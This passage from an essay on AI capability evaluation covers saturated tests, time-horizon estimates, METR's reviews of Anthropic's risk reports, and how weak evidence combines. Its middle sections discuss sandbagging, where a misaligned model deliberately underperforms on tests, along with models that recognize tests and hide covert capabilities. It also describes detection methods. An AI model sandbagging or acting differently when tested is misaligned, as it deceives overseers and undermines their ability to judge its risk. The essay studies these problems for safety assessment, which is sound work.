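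The comparison is a good reason not to treat a long horizon as proof that a model can replace researchers, but it is less reassuring about other dangers. Breaking into a computer system, for example, can be a well-defined task whose success is easy to check, so a model might do it about as well in practice as in a test. Staff may also give better models harder work, which would make the internal figures understate progress.

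These measurements may also come too late to inform a release decision. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a new model's estimate may not be available until some time after its release. A late estimate can still inform decisions about the next model.

### When the main reason for safety is that a model isn't able

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its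 methods would detect a higher risk.

If limited ability is the main reason to expect a model to be safe, capability tests have to be informative at the level where the model could do serious harm without anyone noticing. A low score shows a lack of ability only if the model tried to do well. A misaligned model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and the review found that Anthropic had not confidently ruled out misalignment. The developer has to address this possibility, because it would be circular to assume that the model is honest in order to show that it is too weak to be dangerous.

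Developers have some partial ways to detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. They can train the model on similar tasks and watch for a sudden improvement, which might reveal that it had been holding back. They can also compare it with weaker models, since a new model that does much worse than its predecessor is suspicious. A model also needs some skill to sandbag without getting caught, but relying on its lack of that skill again raises the question of whether a test can show that a model lacks an ability.

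Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models might have stronger covert capabilities and recognize tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities might change suddenly with scale. If abilities do change suddenly, a test result for one model could be of little use in judging a slightly larger one.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report and described the review as relatively lightweight. It is therefore weak evidence about the exact level of risk, but it shows how much of the argument depended on what the models couldn't do.

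### The case for using saturated tests anyway

A saturated test still shows that a model's ability is at least at a certain level, and a developer can treat that as a reason to take precautions before anyone proves that the model is dangerous. Anthropic partly did this with Opus 4.6 when it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage, which its policy required for models past the threshold for automated research.

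Other evidence can also justify a release that the tests alone couldn't. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz wrote that formal tests no longer showed much, and that Anthropic was relying on impressions and improvised judgments. He still thought the company was right to release the model with the safeguards it had, and he considered other companies' systems worse.

Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Suppose a developer starts with a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, then gets three reassuring results, each three times as likely if the model lacks the ability as if it has it. If the results are independent, together they reduce the chance to about 0.9%. But if all three come from the impressions of the same few employees, they may be no better than a single result, which would reduce the chance only to about 8%.

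Comparisons with earlier models can also become less reliable over time if developers compare each new model only with the previous one. If each comparison could miss an improvement of 0.3 units of ability, five in a row could miss 1.5 units. Developers should therefore sometimes compare a new model with a much older one, using tests that can still distinguish the two.

Combined evidence works best when a model is far below the dangerous level. In November, METR, which had access to extensive private data, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but concluded that they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The evidence was enough to judge the overall risk but not to determine whether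 the models had crossed the threshold.

Such evidence can also be harder for outsiders to check than a test score. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR also noted that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, which readers of the public version can't weigh.
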